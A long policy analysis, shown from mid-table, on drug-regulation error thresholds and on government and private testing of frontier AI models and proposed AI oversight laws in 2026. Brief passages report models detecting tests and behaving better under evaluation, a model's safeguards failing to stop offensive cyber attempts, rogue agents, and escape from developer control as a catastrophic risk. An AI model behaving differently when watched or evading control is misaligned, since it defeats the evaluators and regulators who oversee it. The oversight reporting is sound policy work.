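| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the diseases and too lax for five. A pancreatic cancer patient loses about ten times as much when regulators reject an effective drug as when they approve an ineffective one, so such a patient should accept much weaker evidence. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives similar thresholds of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

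These figures probably overstate the case for looser thresholds. Montazerhodjat and Lo counted the entire burden of the disease as the harm of rejecting a good drug, as though the drug were a cure, but they assumed that the drug has only a small effect, an eighth of a standard deviation. Cancer drugs are often far more toxic than the average treatment, so 0.07 may be much too low for them. Montazerhodjat and Lo also assumed that half of the drugs in trials work. If fewer do, the best threshold is stricter.

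The ranking of diseases is more believable than the exact percentages, and it only partly fits the theory of blame. Fear of blame should make a regulator too strict for every disease, but five of the 25 needed a stricter threshold than the usual one. Applying one threshold to every disease explains why regulators were too strict for some and too lenient for others.

In practice the FDA is more flexible than the 2.5% figure suggests. For example, it approved Tudriqev based on a trial with no comparison group. But it still tends to start from a fixed error rate. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that the first approach in the draft is still to hold the chance of a false success to a fixed level.

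### The American COVID-19 test

In an epidemic, a delay of weeks can do as much harm as a delay of years for an ordinary drug. On 4 February 2020 the US health secretary allowed the FDA to authorise COVID-19 tests for emergency use. To authorise a product this way, the FDA needs only a reasonable belief that it may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks, provided no adequate approved alternative exists.

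The change still created an obstacle. The FDA had not usually required hospital laboratories to get its permission for tests they designed for their own patients, but in the emergency it expected them to apply. It authorised the CDC's test first and assumed this would meet the country's early needs.

Within days, some state and local laboratories reported that they could not get the CDC's kits to work. Until they could, the CDC's own laboratory was the only one in the United States able to test patients, according to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the health department's Office of Inspector General. The laboratory that designed the kit normally had two or three scientists and did research, not manufacturing. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some part-time. Another CDC laboratory, under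 pressure to hurry, made the test chemicals and copies of viral material at the same time, which it usually avoided because one could contaminate the other. The CDC then sent out kits before it had finished checking their quality. Auditors could not establish whether contamination or a faulty process caused the failure.

By the end of February the FDA had told laboratories to leave out the faulty component, as Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies came at a 'cost'* recounts. On 29 February it also let qualified laboratories use their own tests while they applied for authorisation. An earlier review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), found that the FDA had been slow to notice how little testing was happening, partly because it had little contact with the laboratories using the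 kits.

The FDA then relaxed its requirements considerably. It accepted weaker evidence, because developers struggled to get samples from patients, and it let some tests on to the market without reviewing them first. By the end of May it had authorised more than 100 tests. The review concluded that this speed had sometimes lowered quality, and that bad tests had reached the market, including some antibody tests, which look for past infection.

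Fear of criticism may have had little to do with the early delay. Neither review cites it as a cause, and the FDA's reliance on a single supplier and its poor contact with laboratories are enough to explain the delay. But the case still shows the harm a wrong refusal can do. In February 2020 the alternative to an imperfect test was usually no test, and every infected person whom doctors missed could infect others.

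### Vaccines in less than a year

A new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years to develop and approve. Britain authorised Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020 and the United States did so on 11 December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

Regulators saved part of that time by starting their reviews earlier. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, used a "rolling review", in which companies sent data as their trials produced them instead of all at the end. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing transcript *14 January 2025* (2025) records expert evidence, commissioned by the Inquiry, that this did not make the vaccines or the trials less safe or effective. Governments also paid for several vaccines before anybody knew which would work. Both methods shortened the wait for evidence without lowering how sure a regulator had to be before approving a vaccine.

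The FDA held vaccines to a higher standard than it had held tests. It asked for at least two months of safety data on half or more of the people in a trial, partly because healthy people would be taking the vaccines. President Trump complained in October 2020 that this would push approval past the election. The agency kept the rule, and its outside advisers debated the Pfizer data in public the day before it authorized the vaccine. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic paper that returns to the 1973 study, found that the accelerated approval of vaccines brought "unprecedented net benefits" through better health and a stronger economy.

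Hallett's *Module 4 Report* (2026), which the British inquiry published on 16 April, calls vaccines and treatments success stories. She reports that the vaccines went through rigorous trials and regulatory approval before the rollout, and that safety concerns came to light quickly. Her accompanying *Module 4 Chair's Statement* cites one study's estimate that by March 2023 the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and over 25,000 in Scotland among people aged 25 or older. The study did not cover Wales or Northern Ireland.

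The statement gives no margin of error, and some news reports stated as fact that vaccines had saved 475,000 lives. Any such estimate compares actual deaths with a calculation of how many people would have died without vaccines, and the result can change a lot with the assumptions. Suppose 10,000 people die in a group where 95% have been vaccinated. If the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths, about 69,000 would have died without it, so it saved about 59,000 lives. If it prevents 85%, it saved about 42,000. People would also have behaved differently in a country with no vaccine. Even if the estimate were wrong by a large margin, the benefits would still greatly exceed the known harms.

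The AstraZeneca vaccine did cause rare and sometimes fatal blood clots. In the spring of 2021, British advisers recommended that people under 30, and later under 40, should have a different vaccine if possible. COVID-19 seldom killed young people, so the vaccine's benefit to them was less likely to outweigh the small risk of clots.

Waiting a few more months might not have revealed such a problem. If a trial gives 22,000 people a vaccine, there is about a 64% chance that none of them will have a side effect that affects one person in 50,000. Regulators can find harms this rare only by monitoring what happens after millions of people have had the product. Hallett therefore recommended that regulators get up-to-date patient data from the whole of the UK. The Department of Health and Social Care published its *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026) in October.

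She also found that the state's payment scheme for people injured by vaccines did not support them enough and needed reform. Fast approval makes reform more important, because a government that asks everybody to accept a small risk, partly to protect others, knows that a few people will be injured.

### When caution is worth the delay

Regulators often treat approval as a one-time decision, but they can sometimes approve a product, keep studying it and withdraw it if necessary. Suppose the earlier drug's effects come evenly over ten years, so it saves 100 lives a year if it works and causes 150 deaths a year if it does not. A one-year trial would show whether it works. Waiting for the trial would lose 80 lives on average (0.8 × 100). Approving the drug now, and withdrawing it if the trial goes badly, would lose 30 (0.2 × 150), so early approval is better.

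Now suppose the harm is irreversible, and a year of use is enough to cause all 1,500 deaths even if the regulator then withdraws the drug. Early approval leads to 300 deaths on average, and waiting still leads to 80, so the regulator should wait. Thalidomide was like this, because a few tablets early in pregnancy did permanent damage that nobody saw until birth.

Harm that spreads beyond the people who took the product is also a reason for caution. An antibiotic that breeds resistant bacteria, for example, could go on causing deaths after it was withdrawn. If the first year's 150 deaths doubled in each of the next two years despite the withdrawal, the total would be 1,050, and early approval would lose 210 lives on average. But delay can spread harm too, as it did when Americans could not get tested in February 2020, so a regulator has to compare the harm from approving early with the harm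 from waiting.

Deaths caused by delay are as permanent as deaths caused by a bad drug, so the permanence of death is not by itself a reason to wait. The case for caution depends on whether withdrawing the product would stop the harm.

A regulator can also limit the damage by approving a product for fewer people. Wardell proposed releasing new drugs early to doctors who had the facilities to monitor patients closely, and in the 1970s Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits introduced a bill for a similar "conditional release". Accelerated approval, which the FDA used for Tudriqev and aducanumab, usually lets any qualified doctor prescribe the drug. It also relies on the company to finish its confirmatory trial, which Biogen did not do for aducanumab.

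## Government bodies that test AI models

No American or British law requires an AI company to satisfy a regulator before it releases a model, as a drug company must satisfy the FDA before it sells a medicine. The American and British governments have set up bodies that test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but these bodies see a model before its release only if the company agrees. The European Union's AI Office can demand access. The United Nations has a panel of scientists that reports on AI but does not test it.

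Testers look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody break into a computer network or grow a pathogen. They may set the model a task and see whether it succeeds, or measure "uplift", which is how much better people do with the model's help than without it. For example, they might give two groups of students the same laboratory problem, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Testers prefer a version without the company's safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and an attacker may find a way round the refusal.

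Testing has become harder now that companies sell agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies these tests, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a huge mistake it made along the way. Testers need to examine every step.

### Powers, money and access

| Body | Can it compel a company? | How it sees models | What it must publish |
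|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | No | By agreement, often before release | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | By agreement, often before release | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Can demand documents and access | A list of the riskiest models, but no test results |
| UN scientific panel | No | Does not test models | A yearly report |

The US centre has had three names. President Biden's administration set it up in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of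 Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By autumn 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

CAISSI runs unclassified tests of models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It cannot delay a release or make a company fix what it finds. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISSI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and gives it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. The same staff therefore look for dangers in the companies' products and defend the companies abroad. America's offshore drilling regulator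 had similarly conflicting aims.

Testers have fairly good access to models. NIST's release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none.

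Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the centre's funding this year at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The think tank IFP estimates the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it under the administration's AI plan. IFP campaigns for a bigger budget, but its estimate is close to what Britain already spends.

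Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the October 2026 budget added £120 million. That budget also set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

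The British institute has no more legal power than CAISI, but it seems to have more influence. Transformer reports that the British institute has over three times as many staff, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for their leading models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since companies choose what to include and some of CAISI's findings may be secret.

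The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission much stronger powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. Makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation. Makers of models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for access to a model's source code. It can also order a company to withdraw a model and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, although many of them fund or promote AI instead of regulating it.

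A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office. Its members must be independent of every AI provider and declare their interests. The panel can warn the Office about a dangerous model on its own initiative by issuing a "qualified alert" under the Act. FDA advisers, whose agenda the agency controls, have no such power. The Commission does not have to act on an alert but would find one hard to ignore.

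The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members, over the objections of the United States. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they summarize the research in a report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so no company or government can easily dominate the panel. But the panel depends on published research, and much of what matters about frontier models is known only to the companies that build them and to government testers.

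### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, but he was gone after four days. The department said it had picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that the White House had abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the government had then labelled the company a supply chain risk (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

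Burns would have been testing models made by Anthropic, where he used to work, and regulators hired from industry tend to favour their former employers for a while. That was a respectable reason to hesitate over him, but the department did not give it, and it could have dealt with the problem by keeping him away from Anthropic's tests.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns. In May White House officials told the centre to take down its announcement of the three new testing agreements, according to the Journal. They were still working on an executive order about AI, which Trump signed on 2 June.

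The order lets companies give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before its wider release, where an earlier draft reportedly had 90 days. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of measuring models' hacking ability in a classified process. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

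About a week later, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. Testing continued. The stated concern was national security. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed account of their abilities might help an attacker. A classified process also lets testers use secret knowledge of weapons. Some officials instead attributed the decision to Cairncross and his allies wanting more control over testing.

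The centre also had little influence on the year's biggest decision about a model. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, for nearly three weeks. The centre, part of that department, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer reports that the test results had little effect and that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the centre was not among the participants when the White House launched a programme in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities.

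Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The department gave no reason. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre temporarily. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

Members of both parties objected to the order to stop publishing. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross on 30 June to support the NSA's role but ask the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). One reason he gave was that the centre's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

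In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, sent Lutnick a longer list of complaints (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). One concerned tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Party's talking points. Trump's own AI plan had told the centre to run these tests and publish the results as appropriate, but the centre had reportedly dropped the subject from its latest reports. That omission is hard to justify on security grounds, because a hacker learns nothing useful from a finding that a chatbot repeats propaganda. Khanna's letter also says that the White House "ousted" Fall, which goes beyond what the department has confirmed.

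The halt was only partial. After it began, the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and a joint study with the British institute of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The study found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In October the centre, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent does something nobody told it to do. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices as the first government guidance of their kind. According to NIST, the centre is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift. The public has therefore lost less than some headlines suggested. But because the recent assessments are of Chinese models, Americans can read more from their government about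 the dangers of foreign AI than about those of the models most of them use.

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. It cited two unnamed former officials. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. That month the national cyber director's office refused to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a campaign group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

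### Political control or capture

These events are mainly an example of political control. The White House could act so easily because Congress has never written the centre's duties into law and the centre's director never had the kind of protection from dismissal that the Supreme Court struck down in *Slaughter*. Bills now under discussion would write those duties into law.

Capture is a poor explanation for these events, because at least one large company wanted the opposite outcome. In the week that Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and talked to officials about preserving the centre's power. OpenAI may have had selfish reasons, since a friendly tester with no legal power would constrain it less than a regulator. But if OpenAI had captured the centre, it probably would not have needed to defend it.

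The events may also amount to politicisation, but this is less certain. Officials removed a director, stopped most publication and brought the staff closer to the White House, but nobody has shown that they changed a test result or demanded a particular one. The evidence was stronger for the vaccine committee, whose replacement members voted differently.

Some people quoted by the Associated Press think that the White House connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. Others fear that officials will mute its findings to please the technology industry. Political control could then turn into capture, because a company that could not persuade the centre's scientists to soften a report might persuade their new supervisors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser and still sits on the president's technology council, has warned that overzealous testing could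 slow the release of models. Business leaders also took part in the argument over Mythos.

### Staff, pay and dependence on the companies

Government testing bodies compete with AI companies for a small pool of recruits. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. American federal pay scales generally stop just below $200,000, while leading AI companies advertise research jobs at $300,000 or more, excluding shares. The British institute can pay more than most of the civil service, and in 2025 it advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000.

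Both governments have still hired good people, often from the companies whose models they test. Paul Christiano, who leads the American centre's safety work, used to run a team at OpenAI that studied how to make models behave as their makers intend. Leung also came from OpenAI. A ban on hiring from industry would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, so the EU's rule that panel members must be independent of every provider probably leaves its panel with less expertise.

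The jobs that testers might take next are a greater concern. Five large companies have testing agreements with CAISSI, so a tester whose harsh report offends one of them can hope to impress only the other four, and a secret report can't impress them. The order to stop publishing may have unintentionally weakened the testers' incentive to be tough. No study has measured whether AI testers respond to such incentives. People who accept a large pay cut to work for a government may care more about the work than about their next job, and private evaluators and universities would also hire them.

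When companies grant access voluntarily, even a tester with no career ambitions has a reason to avoid criticising them harshly. Suppose a tester finds five serious flaws in a model when given early access to a version without safeguards, but only one when it has to wait for the public version. If publishing a harsh report carries a 10% risk that the company will refuse early access to its next four models, the tester can expect to miss 0.1 × 4 × 4, or 1.6, flaws as a result. A conscientious tester would publish only if the report did more good than finding those flaws. A legal right of access, like the EU's, removes most of this risk. Refusing access is also risky for a company, because customers and journalists may ask what it is hiding.

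OpenAI and Anthropic will also give Britain's new biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The government is spending £165 million on the programme, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, and the programme's new laboratory will not regulate anybody. But if its scientists build their work on two companies' models, the government will find it harder to challenge those companies. The government funds the AI Security Institute itself, which is the safer arrangement.

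### Studies of company influence

Two studies have looked directly for capture in AI policy. The earlier, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024), reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. When asked how companies exert influence, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and seven mentioned the prestige of people in the industry, a route to influence in James Kwak's account of cultural capture.

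These interviews suggest where to look for influence, but they cannot show how often it succeeds. They record the impressions of only 17 people, and they covered outcomes that could amount to capture without establishing that any had happened.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and then looked for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five groups, which are direct influence on policy, conflicting roles such as the revolving door, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate. Of the articles, 75 came from Reuters coverage around the European negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits, and 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. Two people read each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion.

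The team found 249 instances, most commonly of influence over public debate, followed by evasion of the law. About half of the articles contained an argument that the team thought served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation. Six of the ten revolving-door cases were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France.

These totals depend heavily on judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. The totals also depend on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the researchers' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, so the figure of 249 describes only their sample of news stories.

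Birhane and colleagues also have a much broader idea of capture than Carpenter and Moss do. They define corporate capture as a process by which public bodies come to act for corporations instead of people, but their list includes "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", which a company can do without affecting any public body. It also includes disregarding existing laws, but a company can break copyright law without capturing the copyright office, and may still lose in court.

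Neither study meets Carpenter and Moss's three requirements. Birhane and colleagues cite surveys in which most people want stronger regulation, but these don't establish which rule the public interest required. Neither study traced particular rules from proposal to adoption, so neither can show that policy moved towards the industry. Both offer plenty of evidence that companies tried to influence policy, but little on whether their efforts changed it.

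Birhane and colleagues' best example of policy moving towards what the industry wanted comes from Europe. The AI Office arranged for outside experts to draft a code of practice that helps companies show they are following the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. AI companies took part, and Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional. To show capture, someone would still have to compare the drafts with the companies' submissions and rule out other reasons for the change, such as a drafter's view that the Act did not require those protections. The companies did not get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the final code.

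The French case of the revolving door shows how hard it is to prove that a company caused a change in policy. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral opposed strict rules for general-purpose models while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, which was close to what Mistral wanted. But the French government had its own reason to protect a rare European competitor to the American companies, and Germany had its own AI company to consider. The final Act kept binding rules, with lighter duties for less powerful models and for many openly released models, which Mistral often produces. Mistral may have helped to win those concessions, but the three governments might have asked for them anyway.

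## Proposed AI regulators and private auditors

The American centre that tests AI models has no legal power over the companies that build them, and in 2026 the White House stopped it publishing most of its findings. Lawmakers, academics and AI companies have proposed other ways to oversee frontier AI, ranging from a promise by the companies to hire auditors to a federal authority that could order a model switched off. By early December 2026 none of the federal proposals had become law.

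### The companies' promise

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that each company should have:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
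- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord contains no penalties. It also does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*).

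On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed that each company would have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet all the deadlines before any outsider had examined a model.

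Fifteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that the companies' safety frameworks, their plans for handling dangerous models, had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but anyone can check this claim by comparing old and new versions of the published frameworks.

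The board committee is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within days he was back and most of those directors had left. OpenAI has since restructured, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, describes early warning signs that the nonprofit is not overseeing safety decisions closely enough.

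### The evaluators

A small group of nonprofits now does much of the outside testing of AI models. One of the best known, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but the companies give it free computing power and access to unreleased models, which they can refuse to grant. METR has disclosed that this support gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

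Companies also decide how much time evaluators get. Before OpenAI released Astra, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to evaluate it in five business days but received four. SecureBio had already narrowed its assessment. A standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

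In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." That is only her account, but it matches what METR has disclosed. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to let evaluators control what they publish.

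Consulting firms have different conflicts of interest. In September Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would work inside the company as evaluators, with access much like that of employees. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies as part of a business relationship, and the press releases about the arrangement did not mention the possible conflict. Accounting firms have had the same problem. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, roughly as much for other services as for the audit.

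Some officials also distrust the nonprofits' ideology. According to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development, and these ties nearly made outside testing unacceptable to the Trump administration. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Ideology can bias an evaluator much as money can, though here the bias would probably go against the companies.

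The tests are also less reliable than a crash test or a blood count. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave better. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more as testers move from a single model to groups of agents, and called the situation "a mess". Even an honest, well-funded evaluator could miss something important.

### Licensed verifiers

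The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It came out of a longer draft that, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, would also have written the government's testing centre into law and authorised $100 million a year for it. Congress now gives the centre $10 million a year.

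The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts heavier duties on bigger developers:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the plan |
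| Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department |

Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The yearly auditor checks whether a company is following its own plan. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough.

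The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. The company then has 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the verifier has seven days to say whether that is enough. The company must publish the report within 30 days, though it may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger the public.

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use, even without a verifier's warning. A provisional suspension order lasts at most 45 days, and the company cannot challenge it in court until the secretary makes it final, except on constitutional grounds. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it.

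The Act would make these orders the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the Act had been in force then, and such a risk had been a substantial part of the department's reasons, the department would have had to explain its decision in writing and offer a hearing.

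Supporters of Obernolte and Trahan think the size thresholds spare smaller companies needless paperwork, according to a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. They also want one national standard instead of fifty state ones. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, likes that the Act does not write a single testing method into law. Verifiers could compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved poor.

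Fathom's chief executive, Freedman, makes a broader case in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*. He argues that because *Slaughter* has ended most independent agencies, the country should protect fact-finding, rather than regulators, from politics. Private verifiers would measure the danger, and elected officials would decide how much safety is enough.

The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to make value judgements as well as technical ones. They must decide whether a model is acceptably safe, which the Act defines as having expected benefits that outweigh its catastrophic risk. Estimating the chance that a model will help somebody make a weapon is a technical question, but deciding how much of that risk to accept for faster medical research is a value judgement. Congress could keep that judgement for officials by setting a maximum level of risk and asking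 verifiers only whether a model exceeds it.

In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's July text would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about safety disclosure, audits and incident reports, but Trahan's version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January will have to start again.

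### California's laws and private governance

California has already passed a lighter version. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets requirements for verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is voluntary, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. An earlier California law already requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks, but SB 813 does not require them to hire a verifier. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise on whether evaluators should have to work inside the leading companies.

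In a 2025 paper, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary scheme he calls private governance, in which the government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball reasons that private bodies can keep up with the technology better than a government agency, and that legal protection would give companies a reason to accept the bodies' rules.

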